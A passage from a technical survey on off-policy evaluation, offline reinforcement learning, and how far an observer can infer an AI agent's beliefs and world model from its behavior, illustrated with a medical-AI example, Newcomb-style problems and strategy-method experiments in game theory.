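A doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted data to correct it. For the policy "always take B", the formula is

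estimate = m + (1/n) × sum over rounds with B of (r − m) / p

where m is the model's prediction for B. If the model predicts 0.3 and the truth is 0.5, the correction averages 0.2 and the estimate is right on average. With p at 2%, its standard error is about 0.038, compared with 0.05 for importance sampling.

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the observer's value for p is correct. When both are wrong, its average error is the product of the model's error and the relative error in p. Suppose the observer thinks the agent takes B in 2% of rounds, but the true figure is 1.8%, a relative error of 0.1. Importance sampling then gives 0.45 on average, which is off by 0.05, and the direct method is off by 0.2. The doubly robust estimate averages 0.48, which is off by only 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

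Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine classification datasets where they knew the right answers but showed the methods the result of only one randomly chosen action per example. Importance sampling and the doubly robust method were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. The direct method had a much larger bias because its simple linear model fitted the data badly.

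If the agent never takes B, it produces no rounds that can correct the model, so the doubly robust estimate is just the model's prediction of 0.3. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, point out that anyone who trusts such a prediction assumes that the model extrapolates correctly, which the data can't confirm.

### Actions missing from the data

Missing overlap is common in practice. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that standard estimators cannot evaluate a newly introduced action, or the alternatives to a system's choices when it always makes the same choice in the same situation. The problem is more serious when the action appears nowhere in the record. A doctor may give a drug to adults but never to children, or may never give it to anyone. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*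 (2026) explains that methods built for the first case fail in the second, because they learn about an action from situations where someone took it.

Without such information, an observer can still calculate how good or bad the action could be. Khan and colleagues split a policy's value into a part that the data identify and a part they don't. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, A's average reward is 0.6, and the agent never takes B. A policy that takes A 70% of the time gets 0.42 from A and between 0 and 0.3 from B, so its value lies between 0.42 and 0.72. The value of a policy that always takes B could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Worst-case bounds of this kind go back to work Manski published in 1990.

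Narrower bounds require further assumptions. Khan and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly an action's average outcome can change between similar situations. Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients up to age 60, and 70% of 60-year-olds who take it recover. If the recovery rate changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, between 60% and 80% of 70-year-olds would recover if they took it. If the rate can change by three points a year, the range is 40% to 100%. An observer can vary the assumed limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. In two partly simulated examples, Khan and colleagues obtained narrower bounds with this assumption than without it.

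Assuming that similar patients respond similarly doesn't help if nobody ever takes the drug. The observer then needs an assumption that connects different actions, for example that two drugs with the same active ingredient work equally well. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes that without such an assumption, data that lack some actions generally can't identify the best policy.

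Another response is to evaluate only policies compatible with the data, using methods that *DOLCE* (2025) describes. An observer might ask what would happen if the agent took B in 4% of rounds instead of 2%, which requires a weight of only 2 on the rounds with B. This does not estimate what always taking B would yield, and if the agent never takes B, doubling the frequency leaves it at zero.

### Treating rare actions as missing

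Worst-case bounds can also be useful when an action is merely rare. In *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) study the difference between the average outcome if everyone received a treatment and if nobody did. For patients whose chance of treatment is below a threshold, such as 1%, they ignore the few treated cases and allow the outcome under treatment to be anything from 0 to 1. For patients who almost always get the treatment, they do the same with the outcome without treatment. The gap between the upper and lower bounds equals the share of patients in these two groups, so it is small if there are few of them.

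A simulation with a true effect of 0.227 compared 95% intervals from this method with intervals from a doubly robust estimator. The effect must lie between −1 and 1, so an interval of width 2 is uninformative. The effect counts as detected if the interval excludes zero.

| Datasets | People in each | Average width (bounds / doubly robust) | Effect detected (bounds / doubly robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
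| Containing a choice with under 1% probability | 100 | 0.46 / 1.90 | 49% / 3% |
| Containing a choice with under 1% probability | 1,000 | 0.20 / 1.35 | 100% / 31% |
| All | 100 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 34% / 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.21 / 0.90 | 100% / 57% |

A single very unlikely choice can make the doubly robust interval much wider, because that case gets a weight of over 100. Larger datasets are more likely to contain such a case, so the average doubly robust interval across all datasets is wider with 1,000 people than with 100. In small datasets without such a case, the doubly robust method detects the effect more often.

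Susmann and colleagues also reanalyzed the records of 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart within a day of admission. For the effect on the chance of surviving 30 days, the doubly robust interval ran from −1 to 1. The bounds ran from −0.10 to −0.03, which suggests that the procedure did harm on average. This conclusion depends on the records including everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' survival. Without that assumption, worst-case bounds always include zero.

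### Learners that avoid what the data don't cover

In offline reinforcement learning, an artificial learner faces the same problem as the observer, because it has to learn from a fixed record without trying anything for itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains why a simple learner of this kind tends to overrate actions missing from the record. It picks whichever action has the highest estimate, and its estimate for a missing action may be an arbitrary starting value that happens to be high. The learner can't correct that estimate by trying the action and seeing the result.

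The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty that grows as the data get thinner:

pessimistic value = estimated value − penalty

Suppose a learner estimates A at 0.60 with a penalty of 0.02, and B at 0.80 with a penalty of 0.40. Subtracting the penalties gives pessimistic values of 0.58 for A and 0.40 for B, so the learner takes A. Jiang and Xie show that if each penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate, the learner loses no more than the gap between the best action's true value and its pessimistic value. If the true values are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, that gap is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the learner actually loses 0.1.

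This learner avoids B because it has little data on B, even though its estimate for B is higher than its estimate for A. An observer could easily conclude from its choice that it expects less from B. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a more extreme case, in which pessimistic learners behaved well on many standard datasets even when the researchers had replaced every reward with zero or reversed its sign. Pessimism kept the learners close to the behavior in the data, and because of how people usually collect such data, learners that stayed close to it had few ways to behave badly. Their good behavior was therefore poor evidence that they had learned which outcomes were valuable.

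A drawback of pessimism is that the learner avoids poorly covered actions even if their true value is high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with two slot-machine arms in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Arm 0 pays half the time, and the training data contain no pulls of arm 1. They trained a group of models on the data, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about arm 1 as about arm 0. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always pulled arm 0, whatever arm 1 really paid. Without a penalty, the agent tried arm 1 briefly once it could act, then kept to the better arm. Trying arm 1 lost it a little reward when arm 1 was worse and gained it much more when arm 1 was clearly better.

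The results on harder tasks were mixed. Ni and colleagues tested an agent without a penalty on 33 datasets of simulated robots, and it beat the best previous results on 7. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets of poor behavior, where there was most to gain from trying something else, but on only 3 of the 15 datasets of fairly good behavior with little variety. Across 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the heaviest. The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, as the competing methods do, so a learner that had only the recorded data might do worse.

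Sometimes a learner can tell which actions are good even when they are missing from its data. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) sets up tasks with ten actions. Each action is described by five numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The data cover only seven of the actions, but the same five weights apply to all ten, so a learner can estimate the weights from the seven and predict the rewards of the other three. In some tasks, one of those three is the best action. A method that penalizes every missing action doesn't distinguish the ones that would do harm from the ones the learner has good reason to try.

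### When the environment responds to the policy

An observer with plenty of data on an action can still misestimate its payoff if the environment responds to the agent's policy. Suppose the observer records 10,000 rounds of Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, played by an agent that takes one box 98% of the time. In the roughly 200 rounds where the agent takes both, the opaque box is nearly always full and the average payoff is 14.8, with a standard error of about 0.1. This is the same average that led the exploring learner to switch to two boxes. But an agent that always takes two boxes earns 5, so the estimate is off by almost a hundred times its standard error even though overlap holds, and more data would only bring it closer to 14.8.

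The error arises because importance sampling changes how often the agent takes each action but leaves the predictor as it was. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, use a notation that makes this explicit. Write V(π, π′) for the value of following policy π in an environment that is responding to policy π′. Then:

- V(always two boxes, 98% one box) = 14.8
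- V(always two boxes, always two boxes) = 5

The record gives an estimate of 14.8, but someone deciding whether to become a two-boxer needs to know about the 5.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the general study of learners whose policies change their environment. It shows that repeated retraining can, under suitable conditions, reach a *performatively stable* policy, which is close to what Bell and colleagues call strongly ratifiable. In this example, the stable policy is again to always take two boxes, which is not the best one.

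Chen and Huang propose finding the best policy by comparing slightly different policies, each in the environment that responds to it. They prove that their method works if the environment changes smoothly with the policy and the learner gets a large enough bonus for keeping its choices random. Such comparisons also help with evaluating policies. Suppose the observer records 10,000 rounds of an agent that takes one box 98% of the time and another 10,000 after the agent switches to 96%. The average payoff over all rounds falls from 9.9 to 9.8. If the observer knows that this average changes linearly with the percentage, they can extend the line to 0% and get 5, the correct value of always taking two boxes. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 1.3, because the data cover only 2 percentage points and the observer has to extend the line another 96.

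An observer with data from only one policy needs a model of how the environment responds. Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, consider a bank that wants to evaluate a new lending rule using records from its old one. Customers change their finances to qualify for loans, so a new rule will also change the applicants' finances. In their setup, the bank sees each applicant's original finances and suggests improvements only to those it rejects. It can use data on who follows which suggestion to estimate how much effort people will make for a better chance of a loan, and so predict how they would respond to the new rule.

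In simulations with 1,000 to 11,000 applicants, the estimated value of the new rule approached the true value as the number of applicants grew. When Vo and colleagues gave the estimator the wrong figures for how much applicants mind the effort, its estimates were wrong. They simulated the applicants' responses using the same kind of model the estimator assumes, so the experiments don't show how well that model describes real borrowers.

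## How tightly does observed behavior constrain what an agent believes?

Off-policy evaluation estimates what an action would actually yield. An observer who wants to predict an agent in new circumstances also needs to know what the agent believes its actions would yield there. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much behavior can reveal about those beliefs. In their basic setup, the observer has unlimited data on the agent's decisions and their results, and knows the agent's goal.

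### Beliefs as a list of formulas

Bellot and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a *structural causal model*. This is a list of variables, each with a formula that computes its value from other variables and hidden factors, together with probabilities for the hidden factors. To predict an intervention's effect, one replaces a variable's formula with a fixed value and leaves the other formulas alone. For example, holding a barometer's needle at "fair" replaces the needle's formula. The formula for rain still depends on air pressure, so the chance of rain stays the same.

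The world has one such model and the agent has another, which may be wrong. The agent evaluates each policy by intervening on its own decision in its model, then chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff. The method therefore assumes that the agent follows causal decision theory, and it infers the agent's beliefs with that decision theory already known to the observer.

Grounding requires that, for every decision, the agent's model match the real-world probabilities of everything the observer can measure in the original environment. The agent's model can still use different formulas to produce those probabilities.

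The *preference gap* between two decisions is the payoff the agent expects from the first minus the payoff it expects from the second, both in the new circumstances. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. If the gap is positive in every model that satisfies grounding, the agent won't choose the second decision. An agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can exclude at least one decision in this way, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can exclude all but one. With only two decisions, the two conditions are the same.

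### Two models of the same patients

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The payoff is 1 if the patient ends up healthy and 0 otherwise. Blood pressure is at one of two levels, 0 or 1, and hidden factors divide the patients into five equally common types:

| Type | Blood pressure | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
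|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

The observer can see only how often each combination of blood pressure and health follows each treatment, not the types. Treatment 1 makes 60% of patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 40% healthy, so a grounded AI that picks one treatment for everyone picks treatment 1.

The AI's owners now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The AI might have either of these models of what would happen to them:

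| Type | Model 1, treatment 0 | Model 1, treatment 1 | Model 2, treatment 0 | Model 2, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share healthy | 20% | 80% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model 1 would keep giving treatment 1, while an AI with model 2 would switch to treatment 0. The models match for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at 1, but differ for the other three types, because nobody has seen those patients at that level. Both models fit all the original data perfectly, so more data from the same environment can't distinguish them.

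### From five cases to two limits

The observer can still work out how large the disagreement could be. Patients whose blood pressure was already at 1 make up 40% of the total. With treatment 1, all of them become healthy, and with treatment 0, half of them do, which is 20% of all patients. The AI could believe anything about the remaining 60%. Once the drug sets blood pressure to 1, it must therefore expect:

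- between 40% and 100% of patients to become healthy with treatment 1
- between 20% and 80% to become healthy with treatment 0

The lowest possible gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 in favor of treatment 1 and 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in favor of treatment 0. Both numbers are negative, so the observer can rule out neither models that favor treatment 0 nor models that favor treatment 1. The behavior still provides some information, because without it both limits would be −1. Model 2 has a gap of exactly −0.4, so no better calculation could raise the first limit.

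Theorem 1 generalizes this. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can exclude decision d* if some other decision d satisfies

P(healthy and already at the new level, under d) − P(healthy and already at the new level, under d*) − P(not at the new level, under d*) > 0

This is the same worst-case reasoning that bounds an action's true value, applied to beliefs. If no alternative satisfies the condition, there is always one grounded model in which d* is better and another in which it is not. A longer version of the formula covers agents that see other information before deciding.

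The condition is hard to meet if the new circumstances were rare in the original data. If treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can exclude something only if more than half of the patients were already at the new level. With the success rates above, 100% and 50% among patients at level 1, the share must be above two thirds. At 70%, for example, the sum is 0.7 − 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, and the observer can exclude treatment 0.

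Knowing more about the AI's beliefs can make up for such missing data. Suppose the AI believes that blood pressure is unrelated to any hidden factor that affects recovery. It then expects everyone at level 1 to respond like the patients who were already at that level, with 100% from treatment 1 and 50% from treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption of this kind also narrows the range.

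### More environments, and changes nobody has described

Theorem 2 covers agents that are grounded in several environments. Suppose a change will set blood pressure and diet to new values, and only 30% of the original patients already have both. If treatment 1 makes all of those patients healthy and treatment 0 makes half of them healthy, the lowest possible gap in favor of treatment 1 is 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55. The observer then watches the AI in a hospital that already controls diet, where 80% of patients have the right blood pressure. With the same success rates, the lowest possible gap is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the observer can exclude treatment 0. The observer can also combine limits from different environments, using one for each treatment.

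A vague description of the change removes all of this information. In Theorem 3, an AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. The lowest possible gap is then −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the data. To see why, suppose the AI believes the change will switch every patient to the other blood pressure level. None of the five types has ever been observed at its new level, so the AI could expect one treatment to heal everyone and the other to heal no one.

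Partial information can help an observer predict what an AI will do. Suppose the AI will treat older patients, 90% of whom have blood pressure at level 1, and both the AI and the observer know this figure but not the reason for it. For patients at level 1, Bellot and colleagues calculate that the gap in favor of treatment 1 is at least −0.55, while the gap in favor of treatment 0 could still be −1. Their formula doesn't always give the tightest possible bound, so an agent may be more predictable than this bound implies.

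### Perceived unfairness and perceived harm

An observer may also want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define unfairness and harm by what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances.

The fairness measure is how much better or worse the AI thinks a person would have done as a member of a different group. Suppose 40% of one group have a good outcome. The AI might believe that all of them, or none of them, would have had a good outcome in the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. Theorem 5 shows that this range always has a width of 1 and always includes 0. An observer can therefore never conclude from behavior alone that the AI considers a decision unfair, or even that it considers it close to fair. In the blood pressure example, patients who were already at the new level provided some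 information, but here none of the people being compared are already in the other group.

In this framework, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a baseline decision. The observer knows how well each decision works overall, and Theorem 6 uses this to limit how much harm the AI can believe it causes. Suppose 90% of patients would be healthy under the baseline and 50% under the AI's choice. Then at least 40% must be worse off under the AI's choice, and at most 50% can be, because only 50% are unhealthy under it. If the observer had no data on the baseline, the range would be 0 to 50%.

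### A treatment the AI never gives

Grounding need not be exact. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities for each treatment to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions, the limits fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They found the new limits by sampling possible beliefs, but moving the full 0.1 of probability in the least favorable direction gives lower limits of −0.6 and −0.9.

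These limits still require data on both treatments, so the AI must have explored. Suppose it always gives treatment 1 and the observer has no results for treatment 0. In the original environment, the AI's choice shows that it expects treatment 0 to make at most 60% of patients healthy, but not what it expects from treatment 0 with the second drug. The AI might believe that treatment 0 works for every patient whose blood pressure is at 1 and for nobody else. It would then expect 40% from treatment 0 in ordinary conditions and 100% with the drug. The gap in favor of treatment 1 with the drug can therefore lie anywhere from −0.6 to 1, instead of from −0.4 to 0.8.

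An observer who fills this gap with data from elsewhere may become confident in a false conclusion. Suppose 90% of patients have blood pressure at level 1, and the AI always gives treatment A, which heals 60% of those patients and all of the others. A separate trial shows that treatment B heals only 20% of patients at level 1. If the second drug moves everyone to level 1, A will heal at least 54% of patients and B at most 28%. An observer who assumes grounding will conclude that the AI won't choose B.

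But the AI has never tried B, and believes that it heals 70% of patients at level 1 and none at other levels. In ordinary conditions it expects A to heal 64% of patients and B to heal 63%, so it gives A. If it assumes that everyone at level 1 responds alike, then once patients take the drug it expects A to heal 60% and B to heal 70%, so it switches to B. Its estimate for B is a spurious counterfactual, since giving B regularly would have corrected it. The observer's trial measured B accurately, but the AI had not learned from it.

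Exploration doesn't always make an agent grounded in the relevant sense. The bounds assume that each decision has the same effects whether the agent takes it rarely or always. This assumption fails in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, and Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable in systems where feedback matters.

### Recovering a world model from competent behavior

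Other theorems imply that behavior reveals more about an agent's beliefs. They assume that the agent is competent across many tasks, rather than that its beliefs are correct.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model if it makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment. The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent gets 1 for predicting correctly whether it will rain. It always predicts "no rain," so the observer knows only that it gives rain a probability of at most 50%. Now suppose the observer tells the agent that, with probability p, someone will make it rain, and that otherwise the weather will be as usual. If the agent normally gives rain a 20% chance, it should switch its prediction when

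p + (1 − p) × 0.2 > 0.5

This happens at p = 37.5%, so an observer who sees the agent switch there can infer the 20%. In almost all environments the theorem covers, an observer who asks enough questions of this kind can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect the payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate.

However, the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. A forecaster who predicts sunshine still finds out whether it rained, so they learn how the other prediction would have performed. An agent that never takes the ten gets no such feedback. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but did not prove it.

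In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that change their environment and can pursue many different goals, including ones with many steps. To find out what such an agent knows about an action, an observer has it choose between two goals that require the same action but different results.

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The observer asks the agent to press it ten times, after committing to one of two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A competent agent chooses "more than 2" over "at most 2," because the chance of at most two openings is 38%. It chooses "at most 3" over "more than 3," because the chance of at most three is 65%. From this switch at 3, the observer can infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 26% and 36%. More presses would narrow this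 range.

The method works for imperfect agents too. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For a true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error still fell as they became able to handle longer goals.

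Their theorem recovers facts about the environment that the agent must have learned in order to perform so well. They point out that the same procedure recovers the agent's own beliefs, even if they are false, provided the observer assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. An agent that wrongly thinks the door opens 60% of the time would switch later, and the observer could infer the error from the delay.

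### Do these theorems cover actions an agent never needs?

Behavioral tests can cover actions an agent never takes only if someone can give the agent goals that require those actions. The test about the door, for example, asks the agent to press the button ten times. If the agent can take on that goal and pursue it competently, the test works even if the agent never otherwise presses the button. If the agent has one fixed goal that never requires pressing it, the observer can't run the test.

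An agent with a single goal reveals far less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an optimal policy for one reward function reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities. The policy shows which action is best in each state, but not how much better it is than the others.

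Richens and colleagues found that behavior reveals even less about agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach a given state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Even if the agent is optimal for every immediate goal, its behavior is consistent with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a method for checking which parts of an agent's world model its behavior shows to be accurate, when the agent is good at some things and bad at others. In a simulated maze, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed the check, and it reliably found both. When they put a pen and paper where it had failed, it often got stuck going in circles. The check requires the observer to know the true probabilities already, so it can confirm that the agent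 is right about an action but can't reveal what an unknown action does.

Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, there is always a false model of the environment in which the same behavior counts as good. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the five is a mistake, but it would be correct if the ten paid nothing. An observer still cannot assume that the agent believes the false model, because the agent may have accurate beliefs and plan badly.

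Good average performance can also hide a serious error about one action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the recovery results to agents that choose partly at random and have low regret on average across many test goals. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, being completely wrong about what one action does in one state would add at most 0.001 to an agent's average error over all transition probabilities. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

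The experiments don't fill this gap, because Richens et al. and Lu et al. both trained their agents on records of random behavior. Those agents had seen the results of actions that a reward-seeking learner with a settled policy might never take.

Testing a belief may also change it if the belief depends on the agent's own policy. An agent may expect taking the ten to yield nothing only because it can prove that it won't take it. If the observer gives it a goal that requires taking the ten, that proof may no longer work, and the agent may answer correctly. The observer would then recover an accurate belief about the ten, even though the agent's ordinary choice still rests on a false one.

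A recovered world model would not settle the medical example either. Richens and colleagues' method recovers what each action does to the state as a whole. The two models of the medical AI already match on that, but differ on whether changing a patient's blood pressure would change their health. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can achieve every goal in one environment without knowing how variables that change together affect each other. Richens and Everitt's method could reveal beliefs about those effects in the tasks it covers, but only if the observer sees how the agent acts after interventions like the one they want to predict.

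Nayebi shows that even a perfect account of what each action does doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Fairness and harm, as Bellot and colleagues define them, depend on such counterfactuals.

### When the goal is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve. Without that knowledge, the observer can't even conclude that the agent that always takes A expects at most 5 from B. If the agent dislikes doing B as much as losing 4, it might expect 9 from B and still choose A.

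Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behavior. In the basic version, the observer knows the environment and assumes that the agent behaves optimally in it. Even then, doubling every reward leaves the agent's behavior the same, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy may also be optimal under two reward functions that differ in more important ways. Watching the agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. But if the observer doesn't know what the agent believes about the new environments, a change in behavior may reflect either its goal or its beliefs.

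The observer must also assume something about how competently the agent pursues its goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how far real behavior can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward is wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that in practice, experts make mistakes and care about things that the observer's description of the situation leaves out. Such an omission can make an expert seem to hold a false belief about an action they avoid.

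Bellot and colleagues calculated how much less an observer can infer in the medical example when the AI's goal is uncertain. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health and agrees with the official measure on at least 90% of the patients that measure counts as healthy. The lower limits on the gap are then −0.64 in favor of treatment 1 and −0.82 in favor of treatment 0. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the official one, both limits fall to −1, even with unlimited data on both treatments.

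## Can an experimenter make an agent reveal beliefs about choices it will not make?

An experimenter can pay an agent for accurately predicting what an action would lead to. This works well for weather forecasts, which can be checked whatever the forecaster said, but badly for actions the agent doesn't take, because the experimenter can't check those predictions.

Suppose the agent that always takes A for a payoff of 5 expects 3 from B. The experimenter asks what payoff B would give and offers a prize for accuracy, but has to cancel the prize in any round where the agent doesn't take B. Suppose also that an honest answer earns 1 more than a careless one when the prize counts. If the agent instead took B in 2% of rounds, an honest answer would earn an average of 0.02 more per round. If it is certain that it will never take B, an honest answer earns nothing extra, so it can give any answer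 without losing anything. Raising the prize doesn't solve this, because a prize worth more than 2 would tempt the agent to take B to collect it, and B would no longer be an untaken action.

### A bet that Ann's own choice cancels

Game theorists have the same trouble with points in a game that the players don't expect to reach. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, illustrates it with a game that we can tell as a story about two concerts. Ann can stay home, which gives her and Bob 2 each. If she goes out, each of them picks a concert without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs (Ann's first) are:

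| | Bob picks Bach | Bob picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one equilibrium, Ann stays home because she expects Bob to pick Stravinsky, and Bob expects that she would pick Stravinsky if she went out. Their behavior reveals neither belief. If Ann gives probability q to Bob picking Stravinsky, going out and picking Bach would earn her 3(1 − q) on average, so staying home shows only that q is at least 1/3.

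Side bets don't narrow down Ann's or Bob's beliefs, because the bets are cancelled if Ann stays home. Ann knows she will stay home when the experimenter offers her a bet on Bob's concert, and Bob is certain she will when the experimenter offers him a bet on hers. The experimenter can't calculate Bob's belief from his initial probabilities either, because that would mean dividing by the zero probability he gives to Ann going out.

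Under the usual standard, sequential rationality, a player's plan has to be the best one at each point the plan allows the game to reach, given what the player would believe there. Suppose Bob can choose between a bet that pays 1 if Ann goes out and picks Stravinsky, and one that pays 0.5 if she goes out, whatever she picks. He chooses at the start, when he believes she will not go out, so he values both bets at zero. Siniscalchi shows that taking the 0.5 bet is consistent with sequential rationality, even though Bob is certain that Ann would pick Stravinsky if she went out, which would make the other bet worth twice as much.

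Siniscalchi's stronger standard, structural rationality, breaks the tie by testing a plan against slightly altered versions of the player's beliefs. Each version gives some probability to every point where the player might have to move. The plan must be the best one under every version in some sequence that gets closer and closer to the player's real beliefs. If an altered version of Bob's beliefs gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that Ann goes out, the bet is worth about 0.001 and the sure amount 0.0005. At one in a million both values are smaller, but the bet is still worth about twice as much, so he takes it. For most payoffs, the same plans meet both standards, but the standards differ over ties, such as the one created by a bet that a player expects to be void.

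The experiment runs as follows:

1. Ann and Bob each report a complete plan for the game, and each chooses between a bet and a sure amount.
2. The experimenter picks one of them at random. That player plays the game against the experimenter, who follows the other player's reported plan.
3. The player gets one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3. They are the payoff from the game, the payoff from the bet, and a small bonus for playing consistently with the plan they reported.

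The other player gets a fixed amount. The bet depends only on what the other player reported, so Ann's moves can't cancel it. She can stay home and still win, because Bob has named a concert in his report. If q is 0.9, she prefers the bet to any sure amount below 0.9, and by varying that amount the experimenter can find q as precisely as they like. Bob has a reason to report the concert he would pick, because he allows for a small chance that Ann goes out. If she does, he wants both the right concert and the bonus.

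Siniscalchi proves that this procedure reveals the players' beliefs without changing which plans are rational for them. The proof assumes that each player has the same beliefs about the other's report as they would have had about the other's play in the original game.

Structural rationality covers surprises from other players, but it doesn't require Ann to imagine surprising herself. Her bet works only because Bob can state his plan. If the payoff of B depends on a slot machine that nobody pulls, no one can report the outcome, so the experimenter needs some other way to find out what B would have paid. The experimenter also has to assume that the agent is structurally rational. Siniscalchi argues that this is the weakest assumption of its kind that still lets an observer identify beliefs.

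### Do people answer as they would act?

In 1967, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the strategy method, which asks players for a complete plan. His players first played a game normally until they understood it. They then wrote down what they would do in every situation and could revise the plan after discussing it with the experimenters. Most later experiments skip the practice and just ask for a decision in each situation that might arise. These decisions bind the player, whereas Siniscalchi's players only announce a plan and earn a bonus for following it.

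The strategy method produces data about rare situations. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which only 5 of 66 first movers let the second player choose. The strategy method produced 66 decisions by second players instead of the 5 that direct play would have produced.

Experiments have tested whether those extra decisions match what people would really have done. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two methods, of which 16 showed no difference, 4 showed one and 9 were mixed. Punishment differed most. In one of their own experiments, 56% of players who responded directly to a deception punished the deceiver, compared with 28% of those who decided in advance. For an unfavorable choice without deception, the rates were 27% and 12%. The strategy method roughly halved the rate of punishment, but deception roughly doubled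 it under both methods.

Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found larger problems with the strategy method. In their laboratory version of the ultimatum game, people were about 18 percentage points more likely to accept an offer when they responded to it directly than under the strategy method. The studies that Brandts and Charness reviewed had instead found fewer rejections under the strategy method. When the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent", the gap grew to 27 points, although the increase could have been due to chance.

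Chen and Schonger's explanation is that the two methods are equivalent in money but not necessarily in what people care about. For example, someone who values being the kind of person who refuses an insulting offer can refuse it on paper under the strategy method, and loses no money if the offer never comes. The companion paper, *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method I*, gives a condition that excludes such cases. The methods are equivalent if a player's payoffs under the strategy method match those from the outcome that direct play would have reached, apart from a change of scale or starting point.

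*Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), the largest recent comparison, tested over 8,000 people online in two simple games with neutral wording. The strategy method didn't appear to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward betrayal or reject fair offers, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. In simple games without much emotion, people's plans seem to be a fair guide to their preferences. They are a less reliable guide to how often someone would make mistakes or how they would react when angry.

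### Paying for forecasts about every option

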